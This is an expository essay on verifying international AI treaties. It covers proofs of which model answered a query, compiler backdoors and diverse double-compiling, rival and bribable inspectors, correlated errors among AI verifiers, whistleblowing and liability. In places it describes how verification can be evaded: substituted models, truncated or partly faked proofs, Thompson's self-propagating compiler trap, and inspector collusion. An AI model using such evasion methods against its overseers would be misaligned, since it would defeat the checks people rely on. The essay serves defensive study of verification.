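Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They were much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons. All these methods verify compliance with technical rules, such as a cap on computation, and showing that the cap makes anyone safer requires a separate argument.

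### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a design for a physical one in *Nature* to address an old problem in disarmament. A state that promises to dismantle 100 warheads has to show that the objects it hands over are real warheads, but measurements good enough to show this would also reveal secrets of the warheads' design.

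In their method, a source fires neutrons through the object, and a bank of detectors on the far side counts how many get through at each point. The counts amount to an X-ray picture of the warhead, so the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture. Suppose a genuine warhead lets about 300 neutrons through to one detector, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 1,000. The host preloads about 700. If the object is genuine, this detector and all the others end up at about 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank image. If the object is a hoax that lets 450 through, this detector's total is about 1,150.

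The random variation in the counts doesn't reveal the secret either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the host makes the preload vary in the same way. The sum of two independent Poisson counts with means of 700 and 300 is a Poisson count with a mean of 1,000, as it would be with means of 800 and 200, so the inspector learns nothing about the 300. The standard deviation of the total is √1,000, or about 32, so a reading of 1,150 is nearly five standard deviations too high.

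A dishonest host could preload 550 for the hoax to bring its total back to 1,000. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead and decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes with which object. A set rigged for the hoax then has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where it reads 850 instead of 1,000. After five repetitions, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues reported a successful experiment with this kind of system, using steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads.

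This shows only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a dummy, other dummies will pass, so the inspectors need a separate reason to think it is real. They might, for instance, have picked it themselves from a deployed missile and watched it ever since. Both sides also have to trust the detectors. The designers made that easier by choosing detectors that record neutrons as bubbles in a gel and so have no electronics to tamper with.

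### Proving which model gave an answer

People who pay for answers from a particular AI model over the internet have a similar problem. They can't see which model produced the answers, and the provider can save money by substituting a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had released (the numbers that define a model).

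A provider could offer several kinds of evidence that it used the right model, but Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that most of them still require a lot of trust.

| Evidence | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|
| A receipt signed by the provider | The provider |
| A statement from a secure chip | The chip maker's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to attack |
| A second run of the same request | Whoever does the second run, who needs the weights, the full prompt and the random seed |
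| A cryptographic proof | The cryptography, the proof software, and the choice of what to prove |

Rerunning a request may not reproduce the original answer, even when the provider is honest, because rounding differences can change it. *DiFR* (2025) therefore tests statistically whether the differences are larger than harmless numerical noise would produce.

Cryptographic proofs have recently become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model gave a reply. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then attaches to each reply a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for one 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens,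 the word fragments that models read and write. For the same model, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single chip, and anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving a reply still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model, so a provider would probably prove only a sample of its replies.

Users need to know exactly what a proof covers. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a FlashProve proof checks a single token by default, and a provider could cut a reply short and prove the shorter version. Solberg's system, also called Sable, proves the whole reply, including where it stops. To do this, it replaces the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model. One altered model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text, although altered versions of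 two other models scored within two points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. The proof is about the altered model, so the provider has to serve that one.

Song's design keeps the usual arithmetic and checks random pieces of the computation, allowing for rounding. A provider that fakes half of the work passes any one check about half the time. Song assumes that a cheat might make 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to be below 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt must succeed with a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁴. To achieve this, the design uses 105 checks in each of three categories. But a provider that fakes slightly less than half of the work is within the default tolerance and always passes. Reducing the tolerance to a tenth raises the total from 315 checks to 2,073.

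*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a proof about a replayed computation is not evidence that the original computation took place. This further gap matters more to a government than to a customer. A state could prove that a permitted job gives a certain output without having run it on the relevant chips on the day in question. To rule this out, the rival government needs fingerprints that the hardware made at the time.

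A state could still use such proofs to show that it ran the certified AI verifier and not a doctored copy, so nobody would have to trust the software's operator. But the proofs wouldn't improve the AI verifier, which would still miss most of the runs in the eighth disguise even though every proof was valid.

### Trusting the tools

The proof software also has to be correct. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. But FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic doesn't promise that all three agree. Someone also has to read the Lean statements and decide whether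 they express the intended guarantees.

Even reading every line of the code might not be enough. The computer scientist Ken Thompson explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, published in 1984. A program called a compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the binary code that the machine runs. The compiler has its own source code, which programmers usually translate with an earlier copy of the same compiler.

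Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen this trick, so he also made the compiler insert both tricks whenever it compiled its own source code. After compiling this version once, he could delete the tricks from the source code, and the corrupt binary would still turn the clean source code into another corrupt binary. Two governments could read all of the AI verifier's source code together and still miss a trap of this kind.

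David Wheeler developed a test for such traps, *diverse double-compiling*, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation. Call the suspect compiler's binary A and its published source code S. The tester first confirms that A, when it compiles S, produces an exact copy of A. (A corrupt compiler passes this too.) The tester then brings in T, an unrelated compiler, and takes three steps:

1. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its binary code differs from A's, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as an honest A would, since both come from S.
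2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A has no trap, A and B behave alike, and two compilers that behave alike turn the same source code into the same binary. C should therefore be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's trap, B lacks it because T has no code to insert it. C then lacks it too, so the comparison shows a difference. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small compiler with a deliberate trap, and the test detected the trap.

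Wheeler's method rests on several assumptions. T must compile S correctly and not contain the same trap as A, though it can have other bugs or traps. The compiler must give the same output every time for the same input. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files must both be trustworthy. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source code, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code. Rival governments are well placed to use the method because each can supply a compiler that the other had no part in making. But neither can recompile a chip, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a scanned chip against its published design among the unsolved problems.

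### What experts leave out

C. Thi Nguyen objects that publishing evidence can make the work behind it worse. In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, he argues that experts often have good reasons that only people with similar training can recognise. If experts have to justify everything to the public, they may invent other reasons for public use, which is the deception that worried O'Neill. Or they may stay honest but make only decisions that anyone could follow, which loses much of the benefit of their expertise. For example, an experienced evaluator might feel that a model's answers about safety sound rehearsed and want to spend two weeks finding out why. If the evaluator has to defend those two weeks to a parliamentary committee, running another standard benchmark is the safer choice.

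Nguyen accepts that transparency reduces corruption and bias. He compares it to surveillance, which also prevents some wrongdoing but has drawbacks. How much transparency to accept therefore depends on whether one fears corrupt experts more than timid ones. Rival governments have unusually good reasons to fear corruption.

A partial reply is to open the evidence to rival experts before the public. Nguyen's argument depends on the audience lacking expertise, but another evaluator could understand why rehearsed answers are suspicious. Many of the readers Cotra has in mind are scientists. Lerner and Tetlock's review of experiments on accountability also supports using a well-informed audience. The experts could then tell the public what they agreed on and what they still disputed. But the public would be relying on those experts, who may all share a prejudice.

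### Evidence that helps attackers

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. Harack's example is a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, since the test may itself contain such knowledge. A state could also rehearse for any test it had seen. He therefore wants the tests hidden from the inspected state and the data hidden from the inspectors, but each side then has to worry about what the other has hidden.

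Proofs can leak secrets as well. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a secret model, so he recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. Song found that if an honest provider sometimes fails to produce a proof because of rounding, the pattern of failures also gives outsiders information about the model's hidden workings.

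Delaying publication is enough for a weakness that engineers can fix, such as the eighth disguise, but a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous. For evidence that must remain secret, the two governments could each send experts to examine it behind closed doors. The public would have to take the experts' word, but each side's experts would work for a government that would be glad to catch the other cheating.

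## The case for rival inspectors who check one another

Experts who would enjoy catching each other out can be useful even if none of them is especially honest. James Madison defended the proposed United States Constitution partly on this ground in *Federalist 51* (1788). He argued that because people aren't angels, a constitution has to make up for "the defect of better motives" by giving them opposite and rival interests. But he regarded dependence on the people as the main control on government, and rivalry as an extra precaution.

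The idea for a verification chain is that no guardian has to be good as long as each stands to gain by exposing another. The treaty institution could employ ambitious, partisan inspectors, and governments could still believe its reports. Economists have worked out some conditions under which this holds, and much depends on whether the inspectors can make private deals.

### Guards in a circle

The criminologist John Braithwaite (2006) argues in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice* that the regress of guardians, in which each guardian needs another to watch it, comes from arranging them in a hierarchy, and that guardians arranged in a circle can check each other. He has long argued for building distrust into institutions in this way so that people can trust one another from day to day.

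*On Accountability and Hierarchy* (Bendor and Swistak, 2024) proves that if everyone in a finite organisation is reviewed by someone else in it, there must be at least one circle of reviewers. A path from any member to their reviewer, then to that reviewer's reviewer, and so on, always has a next step. Because the number of members is finite, the path must eventually return to someone already on it.

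Hurwicz described a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. He said the circle succeeds if watching people makes them truthful, which assumes most of what is in doubt. To show that self-interest can be enough, he described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up through their supervisors. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests, which advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. But Hurwicz also relied on "intervenors", his word for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power to discourage it in others.

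In a democracy, voters can remove officials who tolerate corrupt guards, but they can't read chip records. Bendor and Swistak show that this difficulty is general, because holding everyone to account in an organisation full of specialists means that non-specialists must review some of them. Rival inspectors might make that job easier by giving the non-specialists both sides of an argument.

### When rivals bring out the truth

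Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. The parties in their model have verifiable evidence, which they can withhold but can't forge. Suppose inspectors from both governments know that the AI verifier catches only 36% of the runs in the eighth disguise. The inspected state wants the public to believe in a high figure, and its rival wants a low one. If people currently guess 70%, the rival's inspectors gain by publishing the evidence, and if people guess 20%, the inspected state's inspectors do. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, competition brings out the facts only if somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is.

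One inspector may be enough for an audience that knows the subject, knows what the inspector wants and assumes that anything withheld is bad news. Citizens reading about a treaty rarely meet these conditions, and for them competition alone is generally not enough either. But Milgrom and Roberts found that the audience needs to know less when the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, which seems to be the best argument for rival inspectors. This argument fails if inspectors can invent data, because the public may then hear two conflicting stories and have no way to choose between them. The cryptographic fingerprints described earlier would help by exposing altered records.

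Rival inspectors might even work better than a neutral one. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1999 model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in which gathering information takes effort that the employer can't see. In that model, two advocates with opposed interests either produce more information than one unbiased investigator or cost the employer less.

What each rival can reveal also matters. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half also want the better drug, but buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. If neither company publishes tests of its drug, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both publish, each sells to 34%. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither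 publishes. A single company that owned both drugs would publish. The problem disappears if each company can publish tests of the other's drug.

Their general condition is that each party alone must be able to reveal as much as all the parties could together. If each government's inspectors examined only their own country's data centres, the two rival teams could not expose each other. They need access to each other's sites, which parties to some arms treaties have granted.

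Even inspectors who have access may face a cost for publishing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who each have separate evidence, or none, and can hide evidence but not falsify it. If neither disclosing evidence nor staying silent has a cost, each party reveals exactly what it would have revealed alone.

Suppose instead that a team loses something by hiding evidence, perhaps because the treaty imposes a fine. A team that hides a bad result hopes the public will think better of the AI verifier than the team does. If a second team is also reporting, the first expects that report to move the public back towards the truth, so it gains less from hiding the result and is more likely to disclose it.

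The same force does harm when publishing costs money. A team with a mildly favourable result expects the other team's report to persuade the public anyway, so it saves the money and doesn't publish. Kartik and colleagues show that adding a second party can then leave the audience worse off, even if the two parties want opposite things. A treaty should therefore pay for publication and punish concealment. Kartik and colleagues cite one such punishment, the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

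### When inspectors sell their silence

These models leave out bribery, which is the main subject of Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). A factory owner hires an engineer to sample a worker's output and report how many pieces are faulty. If secret deals are impossible, the owner can reduce the worker's pay when the engineer reports faults, and pay the engineer a fixed wage so that the engineer has no reason to lie. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two can share the money the worker saves each time a fault goes unreported.

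In Tirole's starkest case, the owner learns about quality only from the engineer. The owner then can't get the truth at any price, so might as well not hire an engineer. The loss is smaller if the owner eventually sees some result that depends on quality. A treaty institution is uncomfortably close to the starkest case, because if its evaluators miss a training run, perhaps nobody will ever find out.

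Tirole assumed that a supervisor and a subordinate can make a secret deal and keep it. He thought that most hidden rewards would be favours and that long relationships help people to honour such deals. This may be why organisations use outside consultants and why some states move civil servants from post to post. He drew part of his evidence from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and told managers little. An evaluation team that spends ten years at the same data centre could easily start to side with the people it inspects and report little about them.

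In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and Martimort found that dividing a regulator's tasks and information among several regulators can limit this kind of collusion, even if all of them are selfish. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one inspector has all the evidence against a state, and the state would pay up to $100 million to bury it. The treaty must offer that inspector at least $100 million for reporting honestly. Now divide the evidence between two inspectors. Each one's silence is worth $100 million to the state if the other also stays silent, but only $40 million if the other has already reported. An inspector who doesn't know whether the other has reported can ask for only $40 million if he wants to be certain the state will accept. The treaty can therefore offer each inspector slightly more than $40 million, or just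 over $80 million in total.

The result depends on inspectors making only offers that are sure to succeed. An inspector willing to gamble might ask for $100 million and hope that the other inspector keeps quiet. The result also depends on the inspectors not pooling what they know, because they would then be equivalent to a single inspector.

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects to the circle of guards because its members indirectly control those who monitor them, which gives them an obvious opportunity to collude. He therefore examined a chain in which each accusation goes to a fresh inspector, who can investigate it, accuse the accuser without investigating, or take a bribe to stay quiet. Suppose the first inspector gets $100,000 for an accusation. If the second inspector would catch 80% of made-up accusations, the fine for making one must be at least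 $125,000 to discourage them. But the first inspector would then pay up to $125,000 to keep the second one quiet, so the second needs a reward of at least that much. This larger reward encourages the second inspector to make up accusations too, so the next fine must be about $156,000. By the eleventh inspector, the reward exceeds $900,000.

Strulovici proved that if rewards have any upper limit, no inspector in such a chain investigates honestly. His theorem assumes that investigations sometimes fail, that neighbouring inspectors can always strike a deal when it benefits both, and that no inspector has ethical motives. He concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically, as Hurwicz had hoped. This is a serious problem for the claim that no guardian has to be good. However, Strulovici notes that having two or more inspectors at each level might make collusion harder. Rivalry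 probably reduces how much honesty a treaty needs, because a briber must then win over several people who dislike one another.

### Testing the inspectors

Lazy inspectors are also a problem, because they can skip the work if they receive a flat fee, or invent violations if they receive a bonus for finding them. David Rahman proposed a solution in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Occasionally she secretly takes some money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. He can't tell Ann's withdrawals from a thief's, so he has reason to report both.

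American airport security does something similar when it puts images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens. Police forces have left wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who hands them in.

The two governments could try this on the treaty's evaluators by secretly putting a fault into some of the software they certify. Suppose a proper evaluation costs $1 million and always finds a planted fault, and 10% of the software contains one. Under Rahman's scheme, the evaluators would get about $1.11 million for a clean report on untouched software and $10 million for finding a planted fault. Evaluators who do no work and always report "clean" earn $1 million on average (0.9 × $1.11 million), and so do those who always report a fault. Honest evaluators earn $2 million on average but spend $1 million on the evaluation, so they end up with the same amount, and slightly higher payments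 would make honesty the better choice. But if only 1% of the software contains a planted fault, the reward for finding one has to be $100 million. Rahman acknowledges that real budgets may not allow such payments.

He also acknowledges that the scheme breaks down if the monitor and the worker collude. If the inspected state learned where the planted faults were, it could tell captured evaluators, who would then find every planted fault, collect their fees and ignore the state's own violations. The rival government is the natural choice to plant the faults because it has no wish to share the list. It should lodge a sealed record of each planted fault beforehand, so that it can't later present one as the other side's sabotage.

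### What a second auditor adds

With the earlier figures (chances of 10% for cheating, 20% for capture and 90% for detection), one clean report left about a 3.0% chance of cheating. Now suppose two auditors both report no violation.

A single auditor misses 28% of violations, 20% because the auditor is captured and 8% because an honest auditor overlooks them. If the two auditors' failures are independent, both miss 0.28 × 0.28, or about 7.8%, of violations. Out of 1,000 states, 100 are cheating, and about 8 of these get two clean reports. The 900 compliant states also get two clean reports, so the chance that a state with two clean reports is cheating is about 0.9%.

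If the inspected state always captures both auditors or neither, 20.8% of violations get past both: 20% through capture and 0.8% because two honest auditors both overlook them. The chance of cheating after two clean reports is then about 2.3%. Honest auditors can also share a blind spot, which leads them to overlook the same violations.

| What the two auditors share | Chance of a violation after two clean reports |
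|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% |
| Blind spots | 1.5% |
| Capture | 2.3% |
| Blind spots and capture | 3.0% |

Partial dependence matters too. If one auditor's capture raises the other's chance of capture from 20% to 50%, and they share no blind spots, the figure is about 1.4%. Adding more auditors of the same kind hardly helps. Ten auditors who are always captured together would still leave about 2.2%, whereas three fully independent ones would leave about 0.2%.

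How much inspectors have in common matters more than how many there are. Inspectors with different funders and nationalities are harder to capture together, and inspectors with different training and tools are less likely to overlook the same things. Two firms that compete fiercely may still be easy to capture together if both depend on the examined party for business, as credit rating agencies often do. Two national teams may be hard to capture together but still overlook the same things if they run the same software on the same records.

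### Separate inspectors, shared mistakes

People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in an experiment published in 1986. Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write several versions of it and letting the versions vote, on the assumption that they would fail independently. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They then ran each version on a million random tests.

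Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two tests. The students had worked separately, but many of them found the same parts of the problem hard. The tests were also random, whereas a state that wanted to cheat would look for cases where every program fails.

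AI models have at least as much in common as those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported the same year that AI models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

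Both studies are old by the standards of AI, and exam questions are very different from chip records. A treaty's evaluators would need to measure shared errors in verification itself, which they could do by giving several AI verifiers the same planted violations. The AI verifier discussed earlier missed 16 of 200 planted runs, all of them among the 25 in the eighth disguise. If a second AI verifier also misses 16, but in other disguises, the two together catch all 200. If its misses are also in the eighth disguise, but otherwise unrelated to the first one's, both will miss about 10 of the 25 runs. Each verifier scores 92% in either case, so the evaluators should also report which runs both missed.

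A different kind of check may add more than another AI verifier would. Harack and colleagues recommend combining imperfect tools so that they cover each other's weaknesses. They note that a state can use satellite images and its own intelligence agencies without the other side's cooperation. Satellite images don't depend on chip records, so they can reveal an undeclared power station even if the records are cleverly disguised.

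### Insiders who can report safely

Whistleblowers can reveal violations that captured or mistaken inspectors miss. An engineer who helped disguise a forbidden run already knows about it, and the institution didn't choose that engineer. Suppose the two auditors are always captured together, and an insider safely reports 30% of the violations that both of them miss. If no insider reports anything, the chance of a violation after two clean reports falls from 2.3% to about 1.6%.

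The difficulty is retaliation. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses an official who can threaten to punish whoever reports misconduct. If the authorities always act on reports and never act without them, the official can infer from any intervention that somebody reported. When few people could have done so, it is easy to guess who did. The authorities should therefore make their response less closely tied to the reports.

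Suppose insiders at a data centre send a report in 10% of months. If inspectors come only after a report, a visit proves that someone has talked. If they come in 80% of the months with a report and 20% of the months without one, only about 31% of visits follow a report. But inspectors then fail to act that month on a fifth of the reports, and they make many visits without a report. The protection for insiders may also not be enough in a state that punishes whole teams on suspicion.

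Insiders can also deter wrongdoing when they report very little. Rahman cites a study of New York, where internal investigators assigned honest officers to join corrupt groups. There were only a few of these officers, but nobody was sure who would keep quiet. Someone planning a forbidden run would have the same worry about every engineer they needed.

### False alarms and traded silence

The calculations so far leave out false alarms, but a rival government might raise one to embarrass the inspected state or to search its military sites. Suppose its inspectors catch 90 of the 100 cheating states and also accuse 5% of the 900 that comply. That makes 45 false accusations, so only two in three are true. If they accuse 20% of the complying states, only one in three is true, and people may reasonably ignore the accusations.

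The best reply is to treat an accusation as grounds for a second examination, not as a verdict. If a separate team confirms 90% of the true accusations and 10% of the 45 false ones, about 95% of the confirmed accusations are true. Accusers should have to hand over evidence that the other team can check, and the treaty could punish them for fabricating it. It should not punish honest mistakes, because the results of Kartik and colleagues suggest that making disclosure costly can lead rivals to disclose less.

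A harder problem arises if both governments are hiding forbidden runs and each overlooks the other's in return. Neither then wants the truth known, so Milgrom and Roberts's condition fails. This can happen without anyone proposing a deal. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when parties speak in turn, each may keep quiet because it expects the others to respond with damaging revelations.

Competition authorities face a similar problem with cartels, whose members all profit from secrecy. The United States Department of Justice offers immunity to the first member that comes forward with evidence, which gives each member a reason to fear that another will go first. A treaty could reduce the penalty for the first government to disclose violations on both sides. But a government that expects to deal with the same rival for decades may value mutual silence more than a reduced penalty. Including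 inspectors from a third state with no large AI programme would help, since that state would have fewer violations of its own to hide and so less to gain from mutual silence.

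## The case for liability and the right to leave

Even inspectors from a third state need a reason to report honestly, and Russell Hardin's view of trust suggests one. Hardin saw trust as an expectation that the other party has its own interest in looking after yours. In a passage from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) quoted in the InterPARES Trust glossary, he traced this *encapsulated interest* to the value the other party places on continuing the relationship. A driver can trust a mechanic on these grounds without knowing anything about the mechanic's character, as long as the mechanic wants the driver to come back.

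For a treaty, this suggests that liability and the right to leave could keep a final verifier honest by giving it money and business to lose. Outsiders can look up penalties, budgets and contract terms, but not motives. Hardin's account leaves out people who stay honest even when nobody could catch them. Hurwicz and Strulovici thought institutions need some of these people, but governments have trouble identifying them, so it would help to know how well incentives can keep a verifier honest without them.

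### What a verifier must stand to lose

Suppose the inspected state offers the institution $100 million for a clean report. Let *G* be this gain, *q* the chance that the betrayal comes to light, *P* the penalty, and *V* the value of the future business that the institution would then lose. An institution that cares only about its expected income will stay honest if

$$q\,(P+V) > G$$

With a 20% chance of detection, *P* + *V* must exceed $100 million ÷ 0.2, or $500 million. This threshold rises quickly as detection becomes less likely.

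| Chance of detection | What the institution must stand to lose |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than $200 million |
| 20% | More than $500 million |
| 5% | More than $2 billion |
| 1% | More than $10 billion |

Future business can make up much of this. If the inspections earn the institution $20 million a year after costs, with no end date, and it discounts the future at 5% a year, its mandate is worth $20 million ÷ 0.05, or $400 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty then has to exceed only $100 million. But if the mandate has three years left and no prospect of renewal, it is worth about $54 million, and the penalty has to exceed $446 million. An institution nearing the end of its mandate is therefore easier to bribe. Slow detection also makes bribery easier. If the truth takes ten years to come out, the institution must stand to lose about $814 million then for the threat to be worth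 $500 million today.

These figures apply to an institution that acts as one person. In practice, a single evaluator might take $5 million to leave out a result, while the institution would pay any fine. Deterring that evaluator at the same odds would take a personal loss worth more than $25 million, which is more than most people own or will ever earn.

The chance of detection is the hardest number to raise, since a hidden training run may never be discovered. If that chance is 1%, a $500 million penalty deters only bribes below $5 million. Liability is therefore a much stronger deterrent in a treaty that also protects whistleblowers.

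### Verifiers too poor to pay

A large penalty does little to deter a verifier that can't pay it. The legal economist Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as one of $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. Suppose the treaty institution owns $50 million and the fine is $500 million. Even if detection were certain, the people running the institution could take the $100 million bribe, hide it, let the institution go bankrupt and still profit.

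Verifiers with little to lose may also be careless, though this depends partly on the legal rule. Suppose a mistake would do $1 billion of harm, and careful testing would lower its chance from 10% to 2% but cost the evaluators $4 million in effort. The testing is well worth doing. Under *strict liability*, the evaluators pay for the harm however careful they were. If they own $45 million, they can lose no more than that, so care saves them an expected $3.6 million (8% of $45 million), which is less than it costs. Under a *negligence* rule, they pay nothing if they took proper care, so care removes the whole 10% chance of losing $45 million. This saves them an expected $4.5 million, enough to make care worthwhile for them.

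Shavell proved more generally that the negligence rule can keep some parties careful even when they have too little money for strict liability to work. The rule still fails for parties with even less, which in this example means under $40 million. It also works only if a court can tell careful AI testing from careless testing, so it depends on the informed judges O'Neill wanted.

One remedy is to require the verifier to post a bond, money it hands over in advance and loses if a court finds against it. A bond of just over $500 million would meet the condition for honesty in the example, but few organisations could post one. Shavell saw this drawback in any rule that demands a minimum level of wealth. A chemical plant could cause millions of dollars in losses, but if accidents are rare, its expected losses might be only $100,000. Requiring every owner to have $2 million would exclude some who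 could pay the expected losses. In AI, such a rule would exclude small nonprofits and leave verification to a few large firms.

Compulsory insurance is less demanding for a small evaluator. It has to be compulsory because someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If insurers can see how careful an evaluator is, they can set premiums accordingly, which gives the evaluator a good reason to take care. Shavell found that if they can't, compulsory full cover removes the financial reason for care altogether. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) draws the same distinction. Insurers would therefore have to learn to judge AI tests, which would make them another set of verifiers, but with their own money at risk.

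Insurance is less help against bribery, since courts may refuse to enforce a policy that covers deliberate wrongdoing. Shavell's other remedies include prison, which can deter people who have no money, and making a richer party liable for the poorer one's debts. The governments that fund the institution could afford to pay its fines, but one of them may have bribed it.

### What happened to Arthur Andersen

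Company auditors have long faced legal liability, but courts have often limited it. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence, because a small mistake could have exposed the firm to unlimited claims from strangers. In Caparo v. Dickman (1990), Britain's House of Lords rejected a claim from a company that had relied on audited accounts when buying shares. Investors can still sue over fraud and in some other circumstances, but the people who rely on an audit often have a weaker claim than the company that hired the auditor.

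Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2001 it paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management and agreed to pay $110 million to shareholders of Sunbeam. Neither sum was large for a firm with annual revenue above $9 billion. Andersen also audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of that for work other than auditing.

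Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002, many clients left, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June. By the end of August, Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. The fine was only $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but little of the firm was left by then.

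The loss of future business (*V* in the condition for honesty) destroyed Andersen, while the penalty (*P*) was trivial. Yet the prospect of that loss hadn't kept the Enron audits sound. Most of the loss fell on the firm's roughly 85,000 employees, few of whom had anything to do with Enron, while the partners in charge of the account had reason to keep a valuable client happy.

### Institutions that nobody can sue

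States usually give international institutions immunity from lawsuits, for a sensible reason. Without immunity, a government might use its courts to punish inspectors for unwelcome findings by making them pay damages.

The harm that immunity can do became clear in Haiti. In 2010 the United Nations (UN) moved peacekeepers there from Nepal, where cholera was surging. According to Quimbee's summary of *Georges v. United Nations*, the peacekeepers' base discharged raw sewage into a water source, and more than 10,000 people died in the outbreak that followed. Victims asked the UN for compensation, and when it refused, they sued in New York.

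*Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* explains that the UN is immune from legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity, but that the convention granting this immunity also obliges it to provide suitable ways of settling private disputes. Its agreement with Haiti required a standing claims commission, which nobody set up. The victims argued that the UN couldn't keep its immunity while breaching these obligations. The Second Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court, ruled that it could. In *LaVenture et al v. United Nations et al* (2017), another federal court asked a second group of victims why it shouldn't dismiss their suit for the same reason.

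Philip Alston, an independent expert who advised the UN on human rights, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". In Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016), a lawyer disagreed about the law but thought that the UN, having kept its immunity, should now offer some remedy. The secretary-general apologised that December and announced a $400 million programme, but member states gave only a small part of it.

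Some institutions have less protection from lawsuits. In Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019), villagers in India sued the World Bank's private-lending arm over a coal power plant it had helped finance. The US Supreme Court held that American law gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which has an exception for commercial activity. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that their case was not based on conduct in the United States. Under the ruling, countries can still grant fuller immunity by treaty, and inspecting data centres for governments looks less like commerce than lending does.

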